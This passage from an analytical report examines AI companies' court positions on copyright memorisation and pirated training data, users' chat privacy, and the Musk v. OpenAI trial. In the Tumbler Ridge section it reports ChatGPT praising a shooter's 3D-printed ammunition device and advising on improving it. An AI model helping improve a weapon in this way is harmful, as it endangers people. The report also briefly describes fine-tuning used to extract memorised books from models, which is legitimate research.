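Some of the results hold under the stricter standard. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, which are too long for a plot summary to account for. Fine-tuning therefore brought out memorised text that GPT-4o does not normally output. Cooper considers this plausible in general and cites earlier work by Rando and Tramèr, who extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT in the same way. Their result is closer to the newspaper's case than the results on novels are, although OpenAI can reply that fine-tuning changes the model and that the public never uses the altered version.

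Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o runs alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 a book. For that money, a customer would get scattered fragments and need the original book to put them in order. Whatever the runs show about memorisation, they are poor evidence that fine-tuned models take sales from authors.

### Whether the companies knew better

"Statistical correlations" fairly describes what a model learns from most of its training text. The phrase is misleading when a company uses it to suggest that a model never contains a particular work. If the correlations are strong enough, the model has memorised the text and will reproduce it.

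OpenAI and Google had good reason to know this when they wrote to the Copyright Office. Researchers from both companies had helped write a 2021 paper showing that verbatim training text could be extracted from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. OpenAI was more candid in a public post about the *Times* lawsuit in January 2024, a few months after its comment. It called memorisation "a rare failure of the learning process" and said that it was more common when the same content appeared in many places, an account that fits the later experiments well.

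The regulatory comment and the post are hard to reconcile if "copy" means any stored text that the model can reproduce, but compatible if it means a separate file, as on a computer's disk, which a model does not contain. OpenAI's comment left out something important, because a reader at the Copyright Office would probably have wanted to know about the exceptions. The comment was voluntary, so it is better evidence about OpenAI's candour than the attack on the *Times*.

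Stability AI had a similar problem with its former chief executive, Emad Mostaque. In a remark that Lemley and Cooper quote from a complaint, he said in 2022 that the company had taken 100 terabytes of images and "squished it down to a 2–4 gigabyte file". Plaintiffs like the remark because it makes the model sound like an archive. But the figures he gave help Stability AI, because two to four gigabytes divided among the two billion images he mentioned is one or two bytes each, far too little to hold a picture. The model cannot have kept them all, but it may have kept a few, and researchers have extracted individual training images from Stable Diffusion.

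### How judges have treated memorisation

The accuracy of Anthropic's description of its models hardly mattered in *Bartz*. Alsup assumed that the models had kept compressed copies of the authors' books, and he still held that the training was fair use because no infringing text had reached the public.

Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for Meta in *Kadrey* that month, but stressed that the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of market harm. He noted that even prompts designed to extract text had produced no more than 50 words from any plaintiff's book. This is compatible with the later result for Coates, because the standard test extracts about 37 words at a time. A judge deciding whether a reader could get the book from Llama will care about the length of each passage, but the number of passages matters more to whether Llama contains the book.

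European courts have disagreed about whether an AI model can itself be an infringing copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. A week later, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. ChatGPT had reproduced song lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court found that both the output and the lyrics memorised in the model were infringing copies, and OpenAI appealed.

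The simple prompts weaken the argument that only hackers obtain verbatim text. But lyrics are easier to memorise than most newspaper articles because they are short and appear on many websites, so the ruling doesn't prove that the *Times* obtained its examples as easily.

The Munich court went further in July 2026 in a case against the music-generation company Suno. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte* reports that Suno lost on most points. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' union newsletter The Freelance, says the judges compared Suno's model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some information. They applied US law to the training done in America and still found infringement, in part because Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions.

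No American court has yet decided whether a model is a copy of what it has memorised. The Copyright Office has said that anything contained in a model's weights is a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper expect judges to take a more practical approach and find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. On that approach, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. The consequences could be severe for Meta, because every download of the model might then count as distributing the book, unless fair use applied.

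The *Times* case may be the next important test, and it has also produced a dispute over ChatGPT users' logs. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works and that both sides' fair use arguments were before the judge on 2 November 2026. Microsoft wants a ruling that training on books and news is fair use (Law360, *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*). The news organisations reply that the technology companies want to be free to copy entire articles (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*).

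A brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. The foundation agrees that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but it objects to the chatbot fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers. Experiments on memorisation have no bearing on that objection, because the text comes from the live page and the model need not have stored it.

### Where the training data came from

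Anthropic won on training in *Bartz* but not on how it had obtained many of the books. Alsup found that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from "shadow libraries", websites that offer books without permission. He ruled that keeping them in a permanent library was not fair use. He wrote that Anthropic could have bought the books but wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called a "legal/practice/business slog".

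Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. A jury can award up to $150,000 a work for wilful infringement, and some authors thought the settlement was too low. The journalist John Carreyrou and others opted out and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the search company Perplexity in December 2025. They allege that all six used pirated books. xAI responded only "Legacy Media Lies", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025).

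Meta had also downloaded books from shadow libraries, partly through torrents, a form of file sharing in which downloaders often upload pieces of the file to others. Chhabria treated the downloading as part of a training process that was fair use on the evidence before him. He left open a separate claim that Meta had unlawfully distributed books by uploading them.

Little of this conduct broke a published safety promise. Anthropic's downloads came before its first safety policy, and the 2023 White House commitments do not cover copyright in training data. Still, Amodei's remark, which he did not write for a court or the public, suggests that a company known for caution about catastrophic risk was less careful about other people's legal rights when those rights slowed it down.

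Anthropic changed course before the authors sued. It bought and scanned millions of printed books, which Alsup held to be lawful, but it kept the pirated files. Buying the books was expensive and gave Anthropic data it already had in pirated form, so it is reasonable evidence that the company wanted to comply with the law, or at least feared the consequences of breaking it.

In a January 2024 post, OpenAI said that training is fair use but that it lets publishers opt out because this is "the right thing to do". These positions don't contradict each other, but the opt-out is more limited than it sounds. Blocking OpenAI's web crawler doesn't affect articles it has already copied or an author's book in a shadow library.

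More specific promises came in July 2025 with the European code of practice. Its copyright chapter commits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not Meta or xAI, to respect technical barriers when they crawl the web, avoid known piracy sites and adopt proportionate safeguards against infringing output. It would be unfair to judge downloads from 2021 by these promises, but if a court found that a company had done similar downloading after signing, that would directly contradict its commitment. Outsiders can seldom check whether companies keep these promises, because developers disclose little about their data, and xAI is challenging a California law that would make it disclose more.

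The promise about output is easier to test. Ahmed and colleagues ran their experiments just after the code appeared, and Gemini reproduced three quarters of a *Harry Potter* novel without a jailbreak. Google can argue from the word "proportionate" that no safeguard is perfect, but a filter that lets through that much of such a well-known novel is a poor safeguard.

### Public benefit as a defence

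Companies defending fair use also cite the benefits of their technology. In a 2024 motion, OpenAI compared training to home video recording and internet search, useful inventions that fair use had protected. On 30 October 2026, the company published excerpts from 20 supporting briefs under the title "Fair use benefits everyone" and accused the *Times* of seeking "an undeserved payday". Rijo notes that the post did not mention any briefs for the other side or the one from Wikimedia.

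US government lawyers told the judge in the New York Times case that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. OpenAI has separately asked the government to protect fair use on national security grounds.

OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity two months before it published "Fair use benefits everyone". The two statements are compatible. OpenAI claims that fair use has encouraged innovation that benefits everyone, and a fair use ruling depends on what the public gains and what the copyright owner loses from the copying. A judge has little reason to ask whether the finished model could help a hacker. The statements differ in emphasis, although "everyone" is a bolder word than OpenAI uses when it writes about risk.

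Companies' warnings about jobs are more awkward for their defence. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Chhabria suggested in *Kadrey* that training might fail the fair use test if a model flooded the market with competing works, even if none copied the originals. Alsup disagreed, and compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching children to write creates more competition. If Chhabria's view prevails, authors could quote a developer's predictions to argue that its models will compete with them. They would still need evidence about the market for their books, because a forecast about office work is weak evidence of whether readers will stop buying novels.

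## Privacy promises and positions on user data in court

In the *New York Times* copyright case, OpenAI also fought to keep its users' chats from the newspaper's lawyers. Keeping the chats private served both the company and its users. Disputes in which their interests differ are a better test of sincerity, because a company that values privacy for its users' sake should defend it even when that means losing money or evidence.

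### The order to keep deleted chats

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output logs, including chats users had deleted, as possible evidence of copying. Belanger (2025) reported in *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users* that two users tried and failed to intervene. Wang rejected the first user's request because he had filed on behalf of his company without a lawyer.

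OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, so the order to retain them stopped it from keeping a promise to users. It objected publicly on 5 June, and its duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says this "restored our users' control over their private chats". Deletion also benefits the company, since a deleted chat can't become evidence against it, but OpenAI's argument in court matched its promise to users, who presumably want the chats they delete to be gone.

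### The order to hand over 20 million conversations

The parties also disagreed about how many chats the plaintiffs' experts could examine. The news organisations proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion in May 2025, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October they asked for the whole sample. OpenAI replied that it would search the sample and produce only the chats related to the news organisations' work. By the plaintiffs' estimate, those made up 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations, which would be 200 to 1,200 chats out of 20 million.

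In an order entered on 10 November, Wang required OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats with identifying details removed. On 3 December she refused to reconsider, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains that even chats unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles could show whether ChatGPT competes with them, which matters to fair use. OpenAI had made such chats relevant by arguing that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unconnected with the plaintiffs' work.

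Stein accepted that users' privacy interests were "sincere" but found three safeguards adequate: a sample reduced from tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting who could see the chats. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped phone calls. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*, Stein thought the privacy interests were weaker here because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI.

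OpenAI's best argument was about the second safeguard. In a brief of 10 December, OpenAI (2025) explained that removing names and contact details does not remove private facts, such as a person's medical history or finances. It noted that in 2006 AOL published the searches of 650,000 anonymised users, and two *Times* reporters identified one of them. A targeted search would have protected users better than the order did. The plaintiffs would also have had to study most uses of ChatGPT through automated labels, without reading the chats.

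Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text.

OpenAI's public account of the dispute is less careful than its brief. On its website, the company writes that the *Times* "initially demanded 1.4 billion private ChatGPT conversations be turned over in May 2025". In the brief, it describes the 1.4 billion as a proposed sample and dates the first demand for a whole sample to October. The brief may be more precise because the newspaper's lawyers could challenge it before a judge.

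Neither side was consistent about privacy. OpenAI had asked for the *Times*'s logs of its use of OpenAI's models, and the newspaper had successfully resisted, citing its reporters' confidentiality. OpenAI reasonably asked why the chats of users outside the case deserved less protection than the newspaper's, but it continued to seek the newspaper's logs.

In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer, makes a broader criticism: "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data." That is too sweeping, because many users want a record of their old chats. The criticism is stronger when applied to keeping chats that nobody has opened for years.

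### A legal privilege for talking to AI

While OpenAI was fighting the preservation order in June 2025, Sam Altman suggested that the law might need an "AI privilege". He wrote that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Such a privilege lets a client or patient keep a conversation out of court, even when it is relevant to the case.

A legal privilege for chats with AI would benefit users, particularly those who ask ChatGPT about an illness or a divorce. It might also benefit OpenAI, depending on who held the privilege. If it belonged to the user, as medical privilege belongs to the patient, Adam Raine's parents could probably waive it on his behalf and use his chats against the company. If OpenAI could invoke the privilege independently, the company could keep damaging conversations out of evidence.

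Doctors and therapists have duties as well as privileges. In December 2026, OpenAI's lawyers argued in the Tumbler Ridge cases that the company does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn. Altman was proposing a new rule, while the lawyers were describing existing law, so the two positions don't contradict each other. But if both were accepted, OpenAI would have a therapist's confidentiality without a therapist's responsibility for people in danger.

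Companies' privacy policies are another obstacle to a privilege. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude were not privileged. One reason was that Anthropic's policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to others, including government authorities.

### Consent by privacy policy

A strong view of privacy posed more risk to OpenAI in the lawsuit that Amargo Couture, a ChatGPT user in San Diego, filed against it on 13 May 2026. In Bursor & Fisher's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), she alleges that she asked ChatGPT about her health and finances, and that OpenAI disclosed her queries to Meta and Google through tracking code on its website.

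Meta's Facebook Pixel code makes a visitor's browser send Meta a copy of its request to the website, along with other data. If the visitor is logged in to Facebook, a cookie adds an ID number that leads to their profile. Couture is suing partly under California's wiretap law, which requires the consent of everyone in a conversation. The law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so one violation for each of a million users would come to $5 billion.

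OpenAI moved to dismiss the suit on 16 July. It argued that Couture had consented to the alleged disclosures by accepting the privacy policy (MediaPost, *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit*, 2026). She then amended her complaint to quote OpenAI's publicity, including a report that called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" consulted by 40 million people a day. OpenAI replied in August that its policies make no exception for health or budgeting questions (Drecksler, *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit*, 2026).

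OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 18 May, was in force when the company filed its first motion. It counts prompts as personal data, which OpenAI may disclose to "vendors, service providers, and marketing partners", including "web analytics services". Service providers may use the data only on OpenAI's instructions and "in the course of performing their duties to us". Marketing partners receive "limited information".

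Couture used ChatGPT throughout 2025 and 2026, mostly under earlier versions of OpenAI's privacy policy. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) notes that those versions mentioned only "vendors and service providers", and that OpenAI added "marketing partners" on 30 April 2026, two weeks before she sued. Google might count as a service provider if it only measured traffic for OpenAI. Meta would be harder to classify that way if it used the data to target other companies' advertisements, as Couture alleges its tools do.

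In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, published on 16 January 2026, OpenAI promised, "We keep your conversations with ChatGPT private from advertisers". It also said that it never sells users' data to advertisers, and it repeated the promise about conversations when it began testing ads on 9 February.

If the tracking code did send prompts to Meta and Google, two of the world's largest sellers of advertising, few readers of OpenAI's January promise would think the company had kept it. The consent defence would then contradict the promise's ordinary meaning, even if the policy permitted the disclosure. OpenAI's motion doesn't admit that any disclosure took place, and the company can argue that the promise concerned businesses buying ad space in ChatGPT, while Meta and Google were suppliers.

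A help page describes a more limited practice, in which OpenAI may send advertising platforms identifiers such as email addresses or cookie IDs. WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* found this tracking switched on by default in the two free accounts it tested and off in the two paid ones. Sending an email address is less intrusive than sending a question about an illness, but when users must find a setting to switch tracking off, leaving it on is weak evidence that they agreed to be tracked.

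Consent is a standard defence to a wiretap claim, so OpenAI's use of it shows little by itself, but it is more revealing when compared with the *Times* case. OpenAI argued in that case that users had no opportunity to object to the disclosure of their chats. Six months after losing that argument, it was relying on a user's acceptance of its policy. The two positions can be reconciled, because a user may agree to share data with OpenAI's suppliers but not with its opponents in court. However, the 2026 policy also lets OpenAI share data with third parties to comply with a legal obligation, so if accepting a policy amounts to consent, users have also agreed to court-ordered disclosure.

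Courts don't always accept that users have agreed to terms they could easily miss. In August 2026, a California federal judge refused to send a privacy suit against xAI to Texas, even though xAI's terms required it. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that the judge found the sign-up and chat screens for xAI's chatbot, Grok, did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of those terms. OpenAI's screens may be clearer, but OpenAI will probably have to show what Couture saw when she signed up.

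### The Tumbler Ridge chats

OpenAI and Altman also asked Judge Corley to seal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats, which the plaintiffs had quoted in their amended complaints and in their briefs on where the cases should be heard. On 3 December 2026, she rejected all three of the defendants' grounds for sealing them.

The first was the Canadian police's continuing investigation, but the police had not asked for secrecy, and British Columbia opposed it. The second was the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that limits when providers can disclose users' messages. Bot Mutiny reports that Corley found OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT, or that the company could not itself consent to disclosure. The third was British Columbia's privacy law. Corley called this a "vague reference" and noted that in more than a month, no person or body in the province had claimed a privacy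 interest.

Corley added that a "blanket" request was especially inappropriate because the press had already reported many of the chats. She allowed redactions for weapons instructions and references to third parties, and gave the parties two weeks to file a proposal on sealing the complete logs. The plaintiffs had asked for the narrow redactions, according to CP24. They had also wanted to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, but she refused.

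OpenAI had the most to gain from keeping the chats secret. The shooter was dead, and the province suing on behalf of the public wanted them disclosed. The chats were also embarrassing for the company. *Mother Jones* had reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device the shooter had made with a 3D printer "super cute" and later advised her on improving it.

OpenAI's request to seal everything is stronger evidence of opportunism than the consent defence is, because no rule required OpenAI to make the request. A company that holds hundreds of millions of people's chats may have a sincere policy of resisting disclosure of any of them, but that policy would better explain a request for careful redactions. OpenAI also weakened its position by accusing the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively, since readers can judge that accusation only if they can see the rest of the chats.

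### The demand for a funeral guest list

Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Says Boy’s Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong* that OpenAI's lawyers in the Raine case asked Adam's family for a list of people who had attended his funeral, as well as eulogies, photographs and videos from the service.

Some of this could be relevant, because guests might know about Adam's state of mind before he died, and his parents' claim for the loss of his companionship makes family relationships an issue. Lawyers also tend to draft broad document requests and negotiate later. But OpenAI could have asked for the names of his close friends without requesting the eulogies, and it would not have forfeited a defence by leaving out the request for a funeral video.

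OpenAI made the demands before it pledged on 25 November 2025 to handle such cases with "care, transparency, and respect", so they did not break the pledge. Continuing to press for everything afterwards would have broken the spirit of the pledge. On 17 December OpenAI added a promise to seek only information "relevant to the case". Court rules already require something close to this, and a eulogy might count as relevant.

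OpenAI asked for a list of funeral guests, who were outsiders to the lawsuit, as the ChatGPT users were in the *Times* case. In that case, OpenAI had asked the New York court to protect people with "no role or stake" in the litigation. If it had applied that principle consistently, it would have hesitated before requesting the list.

OpenAI handled Adam's own chats better. It filed the transcripts under seal and limited the sensitive passages it quoted publicly. When his family chose to keep only part of them sealed, OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision. The seal also kept the public from checking OpenAI's account of the conversations, but it is hard to fault OpenAI for waiting for a grieving family to decide.

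### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic took a less protective position than OpenAI in *Concord*, the song lyrics case. By OpenAI's account, Anthropic voluntarily offered a complete sample of five million records of prompts and replies. Wang cited *Concord* against OpenAI, which responded that Anthropic's decision "does not justify invading the privacy of our users". Anthropic's users had no more say than OpenAI's in what happened to their chats. The offer may have helped Anthropic avoid a long dispute, and could also have helped its defence if few of the chats contained lyrics.

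Anthropic also changed its training policy in August 2025. Before then, it did not train its models on consumers' chats by default. That month, it began asking users whether to allow this, with the switch already set to "on", and extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who accepted. Anthropic announced the change and let people refuse, but it gained training data from everyone who clicked through without noticing the switch. The longer storage also leaves more chats that a court could later demand.

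Google and Meta have given privacy less weight when they collected the data themselves. In a 2025 trial over its tracking of app users, Google argued that the data was pseudonymous and not personal. The jury awarded about $425 million. In the *Times* case, where the opposite argument helped its side, OpenAI stressed how easily anonymous data can expose someone.

Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed a suit accusing Google of using Gemini to track people's emails, chats and video calls. The judge dismissed it because the plaintiffs had not specified what data Google accessed, though they may amend their complaint. Users can seldom see what a company does with their data, so this defence can succeed whether or not the company has respected their privacy.

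Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise their advertisements in most countries, and users cannot opt out. That is more intrusive than anything OpenAI's January 2026 promise allows, but Meta announced it beforehand. In court, Meta has tried to shift responsibility for its tracking code to the businesses that install it. After a jury found in August 2025 that Meta had violated California's privacy law by collecting data from a period-tracking app, the company said its terms forbid developers to send it health information. If Couture is right about the code on ChatGPT's website, OpenAI would be to blame under Meta's reasoning.

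## Testimony and internal documents in Musk v. OpenAI

Lawyers and press officers wrote most of OpenAI's statements about its users' data and the deaths of people who used ChatGPT. In spring 2026 the company's leaders had to testify themselves, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, went to trial in Oakland, California.

A trial produces evidence that briefs do not, because witnesses testify under oath and the other side's lawyers can question them about what they would rather leave out. Before the trial, each side must also hand over relevant records, including private ones from years before anyone planned to sue. A note from 2017 is usually better evidence of what its writer believed in 2017 than a brief from 2025, because the writer was not trying to persuade a judge. The public could also read much of this material. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Pretrial Order No. 1*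 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) required the lawyers to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m.

### Musk's claim and OpenAI's answer

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. By September 2020 Musk had given it about $38 million, or roughly 29% of the donations it reported for 2016 to 2020. He left the board in February 2018. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and moved all its employees there, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

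Musk says he donated to OpenAI on the conditions that it remain a nonprofit and that its technology be open source, meaning anyone could use and adapt it. If he set those conditions, his gifts may have created a charitable trust, which obliges the recipient to use the money for the donor's stated purpose.

Musk and xAI originally made 26 claims. Two were left at trial: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit obtained at someone else's expense). AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* records that Musk dropped his fraud claims two days before the trial began and was seeking about $134 billion.

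In its motion for summary judgment, which asks a judge to decide a case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk's gifts were for the organisation's general purposes and so created no trust that he could enforce. Musk had given the money through intermediaries, mostly funds that take ownership of a donation and later pass it to a charity, and OpenAI argued that he had therefore given up any right to sue over it. In its counterclaims, OpenAI accused him of trying to damage a competitor after his co-founders had refused to let him control the company.

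### The mission in court and in public

In its counterclaims, OpenAI wrote that since its founding it "has had one mission", which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people, benefits all humanity. Its public charter uses nearly the same words. OpenAI also told the court that its nonprofit would survive a restructuring as one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that the company told the press much the same after losing its motion in January 2026.

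The phrase "one mission" passes over some changes to what OpenAI had promised, however.

| Year | Document | Stated aim | Openness or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Certificate of incorporation | To fund AI research, development and distribution | Will "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" |
| 2019 | Announcement of the for-profit subsidiary | Safe and beneficial AGI | Investors' returns are capped and come second to the mission |
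| 2020 | Amended certificate | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Will "seek to distribute" the technology when applicable |

The promise to seek open-source release disappeared in 2020, as did OpenAI's original aim of benefiting humanity free from any need to generate financial returns. Brockman acknowledged on the stand that he had agreed with that aim, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*. He also acknowledged that his stake in the for-profit business might be worth more than $20 billion.

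OpenAI has a good reply on openness. The words "when applicable" always gave it some room, and in January 2016 Sutskever proposed that OpenAI become less open as it got closer to AGI. Musk agreed, which is strong evidence against the strictest version of his claim because this was within weeks of the founding and before there was any lawsuit. OpenAI's court statement therefore differs from its early promises in emphasis. The company kept much the same goal but dropped some of what it had said about how it would get there.

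OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who investigated its restructuring into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). Neither objected, and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California that set out commitments about its mission. These commitments were compatible with OpenAI's argument in court, which was largely that Musk, a donor, was the wrong person to bring the suit, because California traditionally left the enforcement of charitable trusts to its attorney general.

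The jury heard very little about this. Judge Gonzalez Rogers's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed OpenAI's witnesses to mention the negotiations but not how they ended. Nobody from either attorney general's office was due to testify, so Musk's lawyers could not have cross-examined anyone about the decisions.

### Whether a founding promise can be binding

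In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring because whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up", as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

By January 2026 the dispute had narrowed to whether Musk's gifts were general or specific. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose does. OpenAI argued that Musk's gifts were general because they matched its existing mission. The judge disagreed. She pointed out that a donation to a hospital for medical research creates a trust even though hospitals do research anyway, and reasoned that a donor could likewise require a nonprofit to remain a nonprofit. She left the question of whether Musk had done so for trial.

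There are good arguments for and against letting donors sue charities. Attorneys general can't watch every charity, and people may give less if they expect a charity to abandon its purpose once it has their money. But charities have to adapt, and that would be hard if any early donor could sue over a change of plan. The California Supreme Court worried about "harassing litigation" against charities when it widened the right to sue in 1964. OpenAI could reasonably say that Musk's suit was an example, since he owns a rival company.

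The judge's reasoning is of little use to people who want to enforce other developers' mission statements. It depends on a charitable gift, and companies such as Google and Meta raise money from investors and customers, not donors. It also works better for a concrete promise, such as staying a nonprofit, than for a promise to benefit humanity, which a court would find very hard to measure.

### Brockman's notes and the founders' emails

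The most damaging documents for OpenAI were private notes that Brockman kept in 2017, which Musk calls a diary. That September the founders were arguing about whether to create a for-profit company and who would control it. Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 20 September Musk told the others to leave or continue as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent word that he would like to continue with it.

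By 6 November Brockman had written that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp" (a public benefit corporation). He added that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

In the full sentence, Brockman was explaining why he did not want to give an assurance that might turn out to be false, though the word "lie" looks like a confession when read alone. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit, which is weaker than a commitment. The for-profit subsidiary came 16 months after the note, not the three months it mentioned.

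Even on this reading, someone who tells a donor that he will try his best to keep a structure, after writing that he truly wants a different one, gives a misleading impression. Brockman seems to have seen this himself, since he wrote that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him". The District Court wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive, which was enough to send the fraud claim to trial. Musk then dropped that claim, so the jury never had to decide what Brockman had meant.

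In another note, Brockman wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without Musk. Musk has since accused Brockman and Altman of "stealing a charity", but the note does not show that Brockman had decided to carry out such a conversion. OpenAI says it later offered Musk shares in the subsidiary and he declined them.

Musk's own records also damage his case. In 2015 he called the nonprofit structure less than "optimal" and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. In 2017, according to OpenAI's counterclaims, he demanded a majority of the shares, control of the board and the chief executive's job in any for-profit version. His wealth manager registered a company for that version on 15 September, five days before Musk told the others to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or leave. Musk later proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would be its "cash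 cow".

Each side used these records selectively. Musk relied on his email of 20 September as evidence that he had made nonprofit status a condition of his support. OpenAI's counterclaims quoted the same email as his reaction to being refused control, then turned to his Tesla proposal, omitting Altman's reassuring reply. Both accounts are incomplete. Musk appears to have wanted OpenAI to stay a nonprofit if he couldn't run the for-profit version.

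In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft, later OpenAI's largest investor, about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, responded, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort in order to build a closed, for-profit one. Neither man was arguing over Musk's terms, and Scott had no reason to help Musk. His surprise is therefore decent evidence of how OpenAI's early promises sounded to an informed outsider, but not of what terms Musk had set.

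A year later, Altman wrote to Musk that investors in the new subsidiary understood they "should never expect a profit". Four months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion for rights to as much as $20 billion. A company can honestly warn investors that they may lose everything while offering them 20 times their money if it succeeds. But Musk would have learned little about how large the profits might be from Altman's message, and the judge saw no evidence that Altman had told him the size of the cap.

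The record is also incomplete, and probably more so on Musk's side. In a brief in a separate Texas case, OpenAI (2026) quotes a September 2025 order in which the California court found that "something has likely gone significantly wrong" with the production of Musk's text messages. OpenAI also filed a sworn statement from xAI's former finance chief that the company's leaders mostly used auto-deleting messages. He now works for OpenAI, and his account describes xAI in 2025, so it does not show that Musk destroyed anything from 2017. It does suggest a problem with judging people by their private papers, since Brockman wrote down his doubts and kept them, which made him look worse than someone with the same doubts who kept no record.

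### What the trial heard about safety

Musk testified first. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, he told the jury that the people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns" and that the alternative might end up "killing us all". On Musk's third day of testimony, Judge Gonzalez Rogers stopped this line of argument because human extinction was outside the scope of the case.

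OpenAI had tried from the start to keep much of the discussion of AI risk out of the case. It asked the judge to exclude Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist Musk had hired as an expert on AI safety. Russell planned to testify that AI carries substantial risks unless researchers make progress in controlling it, and that those risks could become catastrophic. OpenAI called the claim about catastrophic risks "speculative and unreliable", though its own Preparedness Framework exists to manage severe harm from its models.

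OpenAI's objection to Russell's testimony conflicts less with its safety commitments than it seems to. The company objected to estimates of the chance of extinction that Russell had taken from other people and did not adopt as his own. Partly for that reason, the judge excluded his opinion about catastrophe. She allowed his other three opinions, which she thought could help the jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments to Musk by pursuing profit. OpenAI could argue that a jury in a dispute about donations didn't need to hear about the dangers of AI without denying that those dangers exist. Still, the founders had agreed in 2015 that safety "should be a first-class requirement", and a company proud of that history might have let Russell give his opinion about catastrophe.

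The trial revealed little about the quality of OpenAI's safety work. The judge excluded as hearsay a former executive's posts about why he had left in 2024. Under cross-examination by William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, Musk did not criticize the company's safety procedures in detail, but said that a company seeking profit could not be safe. When Savitt asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the report that comes with a new model, Musk asked why it would be a card.

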